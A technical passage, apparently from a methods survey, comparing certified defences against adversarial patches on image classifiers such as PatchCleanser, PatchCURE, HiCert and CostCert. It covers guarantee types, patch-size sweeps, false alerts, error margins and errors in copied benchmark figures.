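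These results are for ViT-B, which has 12 layers, with 32-pixel patches. In the three PatchCURE rows with a split, each feature depends on a vertical band 32 pixels wide.

| Defence | Certified | Clean | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 83.7% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 9 | 46.7% | 80.0% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6 | 47.5% | 81.8% | 34.4 |
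| PatchCleanser, fast version | 55.1% | 82.0% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, robust version | 61.1% | 82.5% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 61.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 |
| Band voting, 37-pixel bands | 38.2% | 73.2% | 0.8 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as quickly as the undefended network and still certifies more images than band voting. Moving the split from layer 12 to layer 6 adds a little over three points to both certified and clean accuracy. To reach 60% certified accuracy, PatchCURE has to mask the image itself, which makes it nearly the same defence as PatchCleanser. Certified accuracy at 32 pixels ranges from 34.9% to 61.6% across the versions in the paper, so the name "PatchCURE" without its settings doesn't identify a single result.

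The fast version's advantage also depends on patch size. *PatchCURE* reports that this version is the most sensitive to larger patches, because each of its features depends on a large band of the image. The 224-pixel image has seven of these bands. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of them, a 34-pixel patch three and a 66-pixel patch four. Two masks of four bands each can hide all seven, leaving none of the image visible to the classifier. If the masks have to remove whole bands, as the proof seems to require, the fast version cannot certify patches larger than 65 pixels. PatchCleanser, at a tenth or a hundredth of the speed, still has useful certified accuracy at that size.

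Speed measurements from different papers are hard to combine. Band voting with 37-pixel bands runs at 0.8 images per second in *PatchCURE*, but the original paper reports 58.7 seconds for 1,024 images, or about 17 per second. Different hardware explains only part of this gap, because the defence takes 62 times as long as the undefended network in the original paper and about 240 times as long in *PatchCURE*. There are 224 bands, so the higher ratio is consistent with each band needing a full run of the network, without the saving from skipping blank tiles. At the lower ratio, band voting in *PatchCURE* would run at about 3 images per second, a little faster than the robust version of PatchCleanser but still slower and weaker than the fast version.

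### What to hold equal

The question determines what has to stay the same:

| Question | Hold equal | Allow to change |
|---|---|---|
| What does this installed system guarantee? | Weights, masks and every other setting | Patch size only |
| How does a method cope with larger patches of known size? | Network, training data and computation per image | Masks or windows; weights only if retraining is part of the method |
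| Is one defence method better than another? | Network, pretraining, effort spent on training, and whether each defence knows the patch size | The defence method |
| Does a new way of training help? | Network, defence, masks used for certification | The training |
| Which system should someone install? | Largest patch to withstand, computing budget | Everything else, including the network |

The third and fifth questions can have different answers. PatchGuard's rerun shows that its window adds a little to band voting, which matters to someone designing a new defence. But a buyer has no reason to run PatchCleanser with a weaker network just because a competing defence can't use a better one.

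Published results often address a different question from the reader's, but some can be converted. A certificate covers all smaller patches, so a defence that certifies 59% at its design size certifies at least 59% at every smaller size. Each point on a retuned-defence curve therefore gives a minimum for one fixed-defence curve at that size and below. PatchCleanser's fixed-defence curve equals this minimum, while PatchGuard's rises somewhat as patches get smaller, and measuring that rise requires a new certification run.

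## Checking that two curves certify the same thing

Two curves can cover the same patch sizes on the same images and still measure different things, because "certified" can refer to any of several guarantees. Most of the curves so far have been for recovery, where the defence returns the right label whatever the patch contains. A detection defence may return a wrong label, as long as it raises an alert when it does. On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images with PatchCleanser, a recovery defence, and 74.3% with Minority Reports, a detection defence from 2020. They used the same masks for both but warn that the figures aren't directly comparable.

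### One mask instead of two

Minority Reports hides one region of the image at a time and compares the resulting labels. In its simplest form, the one-mask agreement rule, the defence labels the whole image, then labels a copy under each mask in a covering mask set, and raises an alert unless all the labels agree. An image has a certificate if the classifier is right under every single mask:

$$f(x\odot M_i)=y\quad\text{for all } i$$

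Suppose an attacker patches such an image and the classifier gives the whole image a wrong label. As in PatchCleanser's proof, one of the masks hides the entire patch, and under that mask the classifier gives the true label. The two labels differ, so the defence raises an alert.

A detection defence only needs to find that the predicted labels disagree, but a recovery defence must also determine which label is right, so PatchCleanser's certificate covers every pair of masks. With 36 masks, the classifier has to classify 36 masked versions of an image correctly to certify detection and 666 to certify recovery. Any image that passes the two-mask test also passes the one-mask test, so with the same network and masks, the detection curve cannot lie below the recovery curve.

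The gap should widen as patches grow, because two large masks hide much more of the image than one. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) applied the one-mask rule to a vision transformer by making the network ignore some of its 16-pixel tiles. Without extra training, it certified 67.2% of ImageNet images at a patch size of 32 pixels, 56.4% at 64 and 37.1% at 112. PatchCleanser's figures are 62.1%, 46.1% and 20.5%, so the gap grows from about 5 points to nearly 17. The two defences used different networks and masks, so the difference in guarantees may not explain the whole gap.

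Whether an alert is good enough depends on what happens after it is raised. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a detection defence raise alerts all the time, which is a serious problem for a self-driving car with nobody to take over. Huang and colleagues reply that a patch may cover the only part of the image that identifies the object. No defence can then recover the label, so an alert is the best available outcome.

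To support their case, Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 20 pixels and padded them back to full size. Certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6% for PatchCensor, from 53.2% to 10.8% for PatchGuard, and from 51.9% to 1.0% for Levine and Feizi's band voting. But PatchGuard and band voting are recovery defences that rely on small pieces of the image, so the test mainly shows that small pieces are a poor basis for recognising small objects. Huang and colleagues didn't include PatchCleanser, which would have been a better test of recovery because it shows the classifier most of the image. They describe it as a detection defence, although it always returns a label and never raises an alert.

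### Buying certificates with false alerts

A detection defence could certify every image by raising an alert on every image. Certified accuracy therefore means little without the false alert rate, the share of correctly classified, unpatched images that set off an alert.

Some defences control this trade-off with a threshold $\tau$ on confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that the classifier attaches to its label. PatchGuard++, a 2021 successor to PatchGuard, ignores a disagreeing masked copy unless its confidence is above $\tau$. This prevents many false alerts, but the defence would also ignore a correct label with low confidence. Its certificate therefore requires the classifier to label every masked copy correctly with confidence above $\tau$.

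HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, uses the threshold to raise more alerts. It alerts if the classifier gives any masked copy a different label from the whole image, or gives a copy the same label with confidence below $\tau$. HiCert certifies an image if the classifier's confidence is below $\tau$ on every masked copy it gets wrong.

This is enough because, when a patched image has a wrong label and a mask hides the whole patch, the masked copy has the same label and confidence as it would without the patch.

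1. If its label is right, it disagrees with the wrong label on the whole image, and HiCert raises an alert.
2. If its label is wrong, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below $\tau$. HiCert raises an alert because the copy either disagrees with the whole image or agrees with too little confidence.

Some images fail even with a threshold of 0.9. One photograph, labelled "flagpole", also shows a church. When a mask hides the flag, the classifier predicts "church" with 0.96 confidence.

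Zhou and colleagues compared these defences on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. All the defences used MAE, a vision transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Its clean accuracy is 82.5%.

| Defence | Certified | False alerts | Right label and no alert, unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau=0.8$ | 42.4% | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau=0.5$ | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% |
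| One-mask agreement rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, $\tau=0.9$ | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At the same threshold, HiCert's figure in the second column equals PatchGuard++'s in the last column, and vice versa. This is because, if the classifier labels the unpatched image correctly, HiCert certifies it exactly when PatchGuard++ would raise no alert, and raises no alert exactly when PatchGuard++ would certify it (apart from ties at the threshold). HiCert's higher certified accuracy therefore reflects a different choice on the same trade-off between certifying images and avoiding alerts on unpatched ones.

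The ranking also depends on what counts as certified. Zhou and colleagues count a correctly classified image with a certificate even if the defence raises an alert on the unpatched original. According to their paper, the work on Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ excludes such images. Excluding them lowers HiCert's score at a threshold of 0.8 from 82.0% to 42.4%, which moves it from 13 points above the one-mask rule to 27 points below.

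False alerts also account for the lead of Minority Reports over PatchCleanser. In their comparison, Xiang and colleagues trade the clean accuracy of Minority Reports against its certified accuracy, so its clean accuracy must count alerts as errors. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both defences certify around 60% of images. Minority Reports reached its highest certified accuracy, 74.3%, at a setting with more false alerts.

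PatchCensor's clean accuracy does not account for alerts and stays at 81.8% for every patch size. When configured for 112-pixel patches, the defence raises an alert on 61% of unpatched images, so a defence can be hardly usable even if its clean accuracy stays constant across patch sizes.

### Flagging wrong labels or changed labels

Detection defences also differ in when they guarantee an alert. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and HiCert guarantee one whenever a patched version of a certified image gets a wrong label. PatchCensor and ViP, a 2022 defence that also uses MAE, guarantee one whenever the patched image's label differs from the one the classifier gave the unpatched image.

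The two guarantees are the same if that original label was right. But if the classifier misreads a speed limit sign in the same way under every mask, PatchCensor still verifies the image, because no patch can change the label without an alert. The wrong speed limit is then accepted with no alert.

Certified accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it counts only correctly classified images. The difference appears in the share of all images that the defence verifies, which Huang and colleagues report next to certified accuracy. These are their ImageNet results without extra training:

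| Patch side | Certified accuracy | All verified images | Verified with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.0% | 80.3% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 67.2% | 73.5% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 56.4% | 60.4% | 4.0% |
| 112 | 37.1% | 39.1% | 2.0% |

Plotting the third column by mistake gives a curve that is too high everywhere and too steep, because large masks usually change wrong labels. The mistake is easy to make. Zhou and colleagues found that the main tables in the published version of *PatchCensor* used the same names for different measures, which a later version corrected.

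If a certificate must guarantee that every wrong label is flagged, the one-mask rule certifies only one of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the classifier already gets wrong. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 certifies about two thirds of them, and it raises an alert on each of these with or without a patch. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a certified ratio, the share of all images with a certificate, which is 93.8% for HiCert. When HiCert raises no alert on an unpatched image, its label is also more likely to be right, at 97.5% compared with 91.3% for the one-mask rule.

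### HiCert's sweep

Zhou and colleagues tested patches from 16 to 112 pixels wide in steps of 16, with 36 masks refitted for each size and a threshold of 0.8. Their plots divide each defence's certified accuracy by its own score at 16 pixels, so every line starts at 1. The table turns the ImageNet results for MAE back into certified accuracy:

| Defence | Certified at 16 px | Share kept at 112 px | Certified at 112 px |
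|---|---|---|---|
| HiCert | 82.1% | over 90% | over 73% |
| One-mask agreement rule | 71.7% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| PatchGuard++ | 45.1% | 48.3% | 21.8% |

Dividing each curve by its first score removes the 37-point difference between HiCert and PatchGuard++ at the start. It also makes PatchGuard++ appear to fall much further than the one-mask rule, although PatchGuard++ loses 23 points and the one-mask rule loses 25.

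HiCert's nearly flat curve comes with a high rate of false alerts, 48.6% at 32 pixels compared with 16.0% for the one-mask rule. The sweep doesn't include false alerts at other sizes, but they can be calculated from the curve for PatchGuard++. With the same threshold, PatchGuard++ certifies exactly the correctly classified images on which HiCert raises no alert. This share falls from 45.1% of all images at 16 pixels to 21.8% at 112, while clean accuracy stays at 82.5%, so HiCert's false alert rate must rise from about 45% to 74%. A similar calculation for the one-mask rule gives a rise from 13% to 43%.

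Larger patches make HiCert worse, mostly by increasing false alerts. When the defence has to withstand 112-pixel patches, it raises an alert on roughly three of every four unpatched images that the classifier gets right.

The flat curve also depends on the network and the dataset. Zhou and colleagues ran the same sweep with an ordinary vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At 32 pixels, all three defences kept about 95% of their certified accuracy. At 112 pixels, HiCert kept 62.7%, the one-mask rule 50.5% and PatchGuard++ 44.8%.

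### Detection certificates and actual attacks

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images from each dataset with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. For each image they made 80 random starts and took 150 steps from each, checking after every step whether the patched image had a wrong label and raised no alert. A single such image counted as a failure of the defence. They designed the attack to fool the undefended network, without taking the defence into account.

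On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on almost every image that the one-mask rule could not certify, so the certificate is close to exact at that size and a better proof could certify very few more images. On GTSRB road signs, the attack succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified images, so the certificate may be much looser there.

The gap between the certified ratio and the share of images that withstood the attack was larger at 96 pixels than at 32. One possible reason is that the proof assumes the attacker fully controls every masked copy in which any of the patch is visible. Large masks overlap more, so many of them leave the attacker only a thin strip of a large patch to work with. The attack may also have been too weak, since one aimed at the defence itself would probably succeed more often. In either case, a detection curve is a less reliable guide to what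 attackers can do with large patches than with small ones.

### Keeping the true label among the top K

Some applications show several guesses, such as a shopping app that may list the five most likely matches for a photographed product. CostCert, the defence in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, guarantees that the true label stays among the $K$ labels with the most votes. It uses band voting, so a patch can change at most $\Delta$ votes.

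Older methods apply the position-by-position count to one rival at a time, checking whether adding $\Delta$ votes to its untouched votes would let it tie with the true label. They then count the rivals that could do so to determine how far the true label might fall in the ranking.

The pairwise method lets the attacker use the same votes for several classes at once. Suppose there are 17 votes, nine for "panda" and four each for "dog" and "cat", and a patch affects three of the panda votes. Panda has six votes left, while dog and cat could each reach seven, so under the pairwise method panda might drop to third place. But the attacker has only three votes to reassign, and bringing both rivals up to six would take four, so panda must stay in the top two.

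CostCert works out this total cost. For a given patch position, let $a$ be the number of untouched votes for the true label and $r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots$ the untouched votes for its rivals. The image has a certificate if, for every position,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(0,\;a-r_i)\;>\;\Delta$$

The left-hand side is the smallest number of votes that would bring $K$ rivals level with the true label.

The difference is largest for big patches. With 19-pixel bands on a 224-pixel image, a 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 votes, so even a unanimous vote leaves the true label only 110 untouched votes. The pairwise method allows each rival up to 114 votes separately, so it cannot rule out that all 999 other ImageNet labels overtake the true one. But the rivals have to share those 114 votes. Bringing one rival level with the true label takes 110 votes and bringing two level takes 220, so the true label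 stays in the top two. In the experiments, 2,365 ImageNet images had unanimous votes for the right label. At 96 pixels, CostCert certified all of them for $K=2$, while the pairwise method guaranteed only that the true label was among the 1,000 classes.

For a unanimous vote, the condition becomes $K(n-\Delta)>\Delta$, which gives a size limit for each $K$:

$$p+b-1<\frac{K}{K+1}\,n$$

With $K=1$, this gives the usual limit of 93 pixels for 19-pixel bands. The limit rises to 131 pixels for $K=2$ and 168 for $K=5$. Under the pairwise method, it stays at 93 pixels however many guesses the application shows, unless it shows all of them.

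The choice of $K$ also changes the height and slope of the curve at ordinary patch sizes. These ImageNet results all use the same votes:

| Guarantee and method | 23 px | 32 px | 39 px | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1, CostCert | 46.1% | 41.0% | 37.0% | 9.1 |
| Top 2, CostCert | 57.2% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 7.7 |
| Top 5, CostCert | 69.6% | 66.4% | 64.0% | 5.6 |
| Top 5, pairwise | 58.5% | 52.1% | 47.2% | 11.3 |

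Allowing five guesses instead of one adds 25 points at 32 pixels and flattens the curve, although the network and its votes are unchanged. The last two rows have the same guarantee, so comparing them is fair, and the better proof adds 14 points. For $K=1$, the two methods give identical results.

The full sweep covers patch sizes from 16 to 112 pixels. At 96 pixels, CostCert still certifies 29.9% to 57.3% across $K=5$ and $K=10$ on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. This shows the value of the total-cost proof for top-$K$ predictions, but it doesn't mean that band voting can recover a single correct label at that size.

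### Other vertical axes

PatchDEMUX handles photographs with several true labels, such as a street scene with a car and a dog. It certifies each label as a separate yes-or-no question and scores the results by average precision, which combines how many of the returned labels are right with how many of the true labels the defence finds, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of images have a certificate.

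MRCert, from October 2026, certifies images that may already carry a patch. This extra guarantee requires its labels to hold under more masks than PatchCleanser's, which lowers its certified accuracy, 39.5% on ImageNet at 32 pixels. Comparing that figure with PatchCleanser's 62.1% therefore doesn't show which defence is better at recovery when the starting image is clean.

### Whether two curves can share a plot

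A simple test is to complete the same sentence for both curves: "If an image counts as certified, then after the worst allowed attack..."

| Guarantee | End of the sentence | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | the defence returns the right label | PatchCleanser, PatchGuard, band voting |
| Detection of wrong labels | the label is right or the defence raises an alert | Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, HiCert |
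| Detection of changed labels | the label is the same as before or the defence raises an alert | PatchCensor, ViP |
| Top $K$ | the true label is among the first $K$ guesses | CostCert |

Curves with the same ending can share a plot. So can curves for the two kinds of detection, if both count only images that the classifier labels correctly without a patch. In either case, detection curves need to follow the same rule for certified images that raise an alert when unpatched, and each curve's false alert rate needs to appear next to it at every patch size.

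A curve for a stronger guarantee can also appear on a plot for a weaker guarantee, as a lower bound. PatchCleanser's 62.1% can go on a detection plot because the defence never returns a wrong label for those images and so has nothing to flag. Its false alert rate is zero. A top-1 voting curve can also go on a top-5 plot. The reverse isn't valid, so the 74.3% for Minority Reports and CostCert's results for 96-pixel patches can't go on a recovery plot.

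## Running and reporting a patch-size sweep

Measuring a certified-accuracy curve takes six steps: fix the test images, choose the patch sizes, run the model, certify each image at each size, check the results and report them. The table to save has one row per test image and one column per patch size, with a 1 where the image is certified at that size and a 0 otherwise. Averaging each column gives the curve. The rows help later with finding errors and estimating the curve's uncertainty.

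### Test images and settings

Every patch size, and every defence in a comparison, should be tested on the same images. If the full test set would take too long, a random sample will do, but the first few hundred files may not. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the first 500 files in a folder sorted by class would cover only ten classes. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy ranges from 4% to 100% between classes, so a result from only ten could be very misleading.

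Settings such as band width should be chosen on different images from those used to report results. Levine and Feizi did this, and certified accuracy was lower on the reporting images each time: 52.4% instead of 53.2% on MNIST, 57.6% instead of 58.1% on CIFAR-10, and 13.9% instead of 14.5% on ImageNet. These differences are small enough to be chance, but some drop is expected because the setting that does best on one set of images usually does so partly by luck.

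### Choosing the sizes

A sweep should include the sizes that other papers report, which are 23, 32 and 39 pixels on ImageNet and 2 and 5 pixels on CIFAR-10.

The other sizes should fall on both sides of each point where the proof predicts a change. PatchGuard's window grows after 24, 32 and 40 pixels, so a test at 32 pixels should be paired with one at 33. The fast version of PatchCURE has steps between 33 and 34 pixels and between 65 and 66. For band voting, it is most important to test on both sides of the size limit, which is 93 pixels with 19-pixel bands. Testing this way shows sudden drops that would look gradual with evenly spaced sizes.

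The sweep should continue until certified accuracy reaches zero or the patch is larger than any an attacker could plausibly use. Suppose a camera system crops each road sign and enlarges it to 224 pixels wide. A 15-centimetre sticker on a 60-centimetre sign then spans a quarter of the image's width, or 56 pixels. A sweep that stops at 39 pixels doesn't measure certified accuracy against a sticker of that size.

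### Running the model

A voting defence needs to run only once per image if the label and position of each vote are saved. The $2\Delta$ rule needs only the total for each label, but the position-by-position count also needs the positions. For 50,000 ImageNet images with 224 bands each, there are 11.2 million labels to save, which take about 22 megabytes at two bytes per label.

With the votes saved, there is no need to pick sizes at all. If the right label leads every rival by at least $L$ votes and the bands are $b$ pixels wide, the $2\Delta$ rule certifies the image up to a patch side of

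$$P=\left\lceil\frac L2\right\rceil-b$$

or at no size if this is below 1. For example, an image with 160 votes for the right label and 40 for the closest rival has a lead of 120, so 19-pixel bands certify it up to 41 pixels. Calculating $P$ for every image gives the curve at every pixel.

Levine and Feizi certified their CIFAR-10 models at a range of patch sizes and still found high certified accuracy against 9 × 9 patches. The best band width seemed to be the same at every patch size, so they suggested that a single trained model can defend against many sizes.

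A masking defence needs new predictions whenever its masks change. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser makes up to 666 predictions to certify an image, or up to 33 million for the ImageNet validation set. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* reports that an undefended ViT-B classifies 1,024 images in 0.95 seconds. At that speed, PatchCleanser would take up to 8.6 hours for each design size, while band voting with ViT-B would take about 26 minutes for the whole curve.

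Certification can stop at the first wrong label, which saves time on images that fail, but storing every masked prediction makes it possible to test other rules later. Zhou and colleagues compared three detection defences that all use the same 36 masked predictions and their confidence scores. Once these were available, certifying the whole test set took less than a second for each configuration.

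### Checking for rises and other errors

For a fixed defence, any rise in the curve is an error. An image certified at one patch size is also certified at every smaller size, so each row of the table must be a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s. Each row has to be checked separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. The images may be in a different order at two of the sizes, or the defence may sample its votes at random and draw a new sample for each size. The remedy is to fix the code and rerun the sweep, because smoothing the curve would only hide the error.

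If a masking defence gets new masks for each size, the curve can rise without any error. By the mask formulas of Xiang and colleagues, PatchCleanser uses 64-pixel masks for both 32-pixel and 33-pixel patches. Only their positions differ:

| Patch side | Mask side | First pixel of each mask along one axis |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 0, 33, 66, 99, 132, 160 |
| 33 | 64 | 0, 32, 64, 96, 128, 160 |

The masks for a 33-pixel patch are no larger than those for a 32-pixel patch, so some images may have a certificate at 33 pixels but not at 32, and certified accuracy could rise or fall slightly between the two sizes.

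The correction is simple, because masks designed for 33-pixel patches also cover every 32-pixel patch. If $C_d(d)$ is the measured certified accuracy of the defence designed for size $d$, the best value available at size $p$ is

$$C^*(p)=\max_{d\ge p} C_d(d)$$

over the design sizes in the sweep. In an invented case with 62.1% at 32 pixels and 62.3% at 33, the corrected curve is at 62.3% for both sizes, and the report should mention that the first value comes from the masks for 33 pixels. The maximum has to compare whole defences. Counting an image as certified because at least one of several mask sets certifies it would describe a defence that nobody can install.

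Certified accuracy must also not exceed clean accuracy or accuracy under any attack on the same images. Xiang and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. With one random patch position and 100 attack steps, PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of them correctly. With ten positions and 200 steps, this fell to 69.9%, still above the certified accuracy of 63.6%. They optimised the patches against the undefended network, so an attack designed for PatchCleanser would probably bring accuracy closer to 63.6%. A result below 63.6% would have meant there was a mistake in the code or the proof.

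### Sampling error

The 95% margin for certified accuracy $C$ at one patch size, measured on $N$ random images, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{N}}$$

The table gives this margin for certified accuracy near 50%. The last column lists Xiang and colleagues' published results for the same defence, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer, on ImageNet samples of different sizes.

| Test images | Margin at one size | Margin for a whole fixed-defence curve | PatchCleanser, 2% patch |
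|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.1 points | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.3 points | 63.6% |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.9 points | 62.2% |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.6 points | 62.1% |

The third column gives the margin within which, with at least 95% confidence, the true curve stays of the measured one at every patch size at once. This margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2N)}$ and comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a general result about measured distributions.

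Two defences tested on the same images allow a more precise comparison, because the images that both certify, or that neither does, don't affect the difference. Let $u$ be the number of images that only the first defence certifies and $v$ the number that only the second does. The difference in certified accuracy is $(u-v)/N$, with a 95% margin of about

$$\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{N}}$$

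Suppose two defences certify 62% and 61% of the same 5,000 images, with $u=150$ and $v=100$. The difference is 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of 0.6 points. If the results came from two separate samples of 5,000, the margin would be 1.9 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. Under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, if the two defences were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.002.

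The same formula works for two points on one curve. On a fixed-defence curve, no image has a certificate only at the larger size, so $v=0$. Band voting with ViT-B falls by 4.0 points between 32 and 39 pixels. With 50,000 images, the margin for that drop is 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 for each of the two results.

A bootstrap gives margins for any curve, including a retuned-defence curve, where the inequality above doesn't apply:

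1. Draw $N$ rows from the table at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the columns to get a new curve.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and, at each patch size, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Each draw has to take an image's whole row. An easy image usually has certificates at many sizes, so a sample with many easy images raises the whole curve. The ranges from step 3 apply to one size at a time, so the chance that the true curve falls outside the range for at least one size is greater than 5%.

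The bootstrap fails where the measured curve is at zero. If none of 500 images has a certificate, every resample also gives exactly 0%, although the true share could be as high as 0.6%. The exception is a patch beyond the size limit of a voting defence, where the true share is provably zero. None of these margins covers the randomness of training, which only repeated training runs can measure.

### What the usual formats leave out

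Many ImageNet papers give a table of results for 1%, 2% and 3% patches. This makes it easy to compare papers, but all three sizes are below 40 pixels, so the table doesn't show where a curve ends. A single row can also combine several defences, like the one for PatchGuard's three models in the main table of *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. The appendix of the longer version gives each model its own row:

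| PatchGuard model | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 1% | 32.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Designed for 2% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0 |
| Designed for 3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |

This layout is much clearer, although the repeated figures are only lower bounds.

A sweep in 16-pixel steps, like the one for HiCert by Zhou and colleagues, shows the overall shape of the curve, but 32 pixels is the only standard ImageNet size it includes. Regular spacing can also line up with the drops in a defence's curve. With PatchGuard, for example, a sweep in steps of 16 would include only sizes just before a drop, so straight lines between the points would overstate certified accuracy at most other sizes.

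The Princeton leaderboard, which Xiang maintains on GitHub at inspire-group/patch-defense-leaderboard, reduces each curve to one number, certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet. Comments mark the best results for known and for unknown patch sizes, but only four of the 42 recovery entries have such a comment. None of the nine PatchCleanser entries does, although PatchCleanser needs to know the patch size.

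A mirror of the leaderboard stored in August 2025 has no entry dated after October 2023. It doesn't include PatchCURE, for example. Anyone who cites a ranking from the leaderboard should check the original repository and give the date.

### Errors in copied figures

Many comparison tables copy older results from other papers, mistakes included. The leaderboard's mirror lists 49.8% for one version of ViP, which would be the highest certified accuracy for an unknown patch size. The correct figure is probably 39.8%, because the list is sorted by certified accuracy and this entry comes between 40.6% and 38.3%. The leaderboard also gives 0% for the interval-bound defence of Chiang and colleagues, but this is a placeholder because the method takes too much computation to run on ImageNet.

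A more serious error concerns patch size. The PatchCleanser paper and *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* both list these CIFAR-10 results for older defences:

| Defence | Smaller patch | Larger patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 44.2% | 9.3% |
| Band voting | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with bands | 69.2% | 57.7% |

The columns in the PatchCleanser paper are headed 0.4% and 2.4% of the image, which is 2 × 2 and 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR. The columns in the other paper are headed 2 × 2 and 4 × 4, but a 4 × 4 patch covers only 1.6% of a CIFAR image.

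The original papers support the first version. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchGuard on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 0.4% and 2.4% of the image. Levine and Feizi report 57.6% for band voting against 5 × 5 patches, close to the copied 56.2%. The 4 × 4 heading is therefore wrong for these older defences. The longer version has the same heading and describes one PatchGuard model as designed for 4 × 4 patches, so the error isn't confined to a single table. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022), which improves band voting by changing how the model is trained, then repeats PatchGuard's 57.7% as a 4 × 4 result.

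How much this matters depends on which patch size the researchers used for their own models, which are in the same column. If they used 5 × 5 patches, only the heading is wrong. If they used 4 × 4 patches, their models were tested on smaller patches than the older defences, which is an easier test. In that case, their best model, ViT-B, drops from 78.1% at 2 × 2 to 67.6% at 4 × 4, or about 5 points per pixel of patch width. At that rate it would certify about 62% at 5 × 5, and its lead over the older band-voting result would shrink from 11 points to about 6. Someone could settle this by rerunning the public code.

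Copied figures can also disagree because they come from different versions of a defence. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists 21.9% for Clipped BagNet against 1% patches on ImageNet, while Xiang and colleagues list 13.4%. The difference may come from the networks used. The leaderboard has four Clipped BagNet results against 2% patches, from 1.9% to 14.4%, on networks with different window sizes and clean accuracies.

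A column such as clean accuracy can mean different things in different sources. ViP's detection result has a certified accuracy of 74.6% both on the leaderboard and in the HiCert paper. Its clean accuracy is 74.6% on the leaderboard, which counts alerts as errors, and 83.7% in the HiCert paper, which uses the accuracy of the undefended classifier. Zhou and colleagues write that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy from ViP's 9.1 points to 0.1, but ViP's gap is zero under the leaderboard's definition.

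Zhou and colleagues also found that the main table and the detailed table in the corrected version of the PatchCensor paper give different results for GTSRB, the road-sign dataset. They used the detailed table. It is safest to copy a result from the paper that first reported it, along with its patch size in pixels, network and guarantee, and to note the paper's version.

### A model report

This report covers band voting with ViT-B and 19-pixel bands. The measurements come from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, and the size limit and margins follow from the formulas above.

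| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Recovery: the defence returns the right label |
| Attacker | One square patch with any content, anywhere on the 224 × 224 image |
| Type of curve | Fixed-defence: the same weights and bands at every patch size |
| Network | ViT-B with public ImageNet weights, then 30 epochs of training on images with one random 19-pixel band visible |
| Proof | Votes from all 224 bands; the right label must lead by more than $2(p+18)$ votes |
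| Test images | ImageNet validation set; margins assume all 50,000 images |
| Clean accuracy | 69.3% (±0.4) |
| Certified at 23 px | 43.8% (±0.4) |
| Certified at 32 px | 38.3% (±0.4) |
| Certified at 39 px | 34.3% (±0.4) |
| Size limit | 93 px; certified accuracy is zero for larger patches |
| Computation | 31.5 seconds per 1,024 images on one A100 GPU, without loading the data |
| Outside the margins | Differences between training runs |

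An abstract or caption with room for only one sentence can summarise the sweep like this: "ViT-B with 19-pixel band voting certifies 38.3% (±0.4) of ImageNet images against any single 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, with 69.3% clean accuracy, and cannot certify any image against patches wider than 93 pixels."

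## Comparing curves that fall at different rates or cross

One defence dominates another if it certifies more images at every patch size that matters. It then gives the better guarantee, and no summary score is needed. The comparison is meaningful only if the two curves use the same images, attacker and kind of guarantee, and are either both fixed-defence curves or both retuned ones.

If defence A dominates defence B, so that its curve is at least as high at every patch size with a positive weight, then A scores at least as high on the weighted average $\sum_p w(p)\,C(p)$, whatever the non-negative weights $w(p)$ are. Two people who disagree about which patch sizes matter will therefore still choose the same defence.

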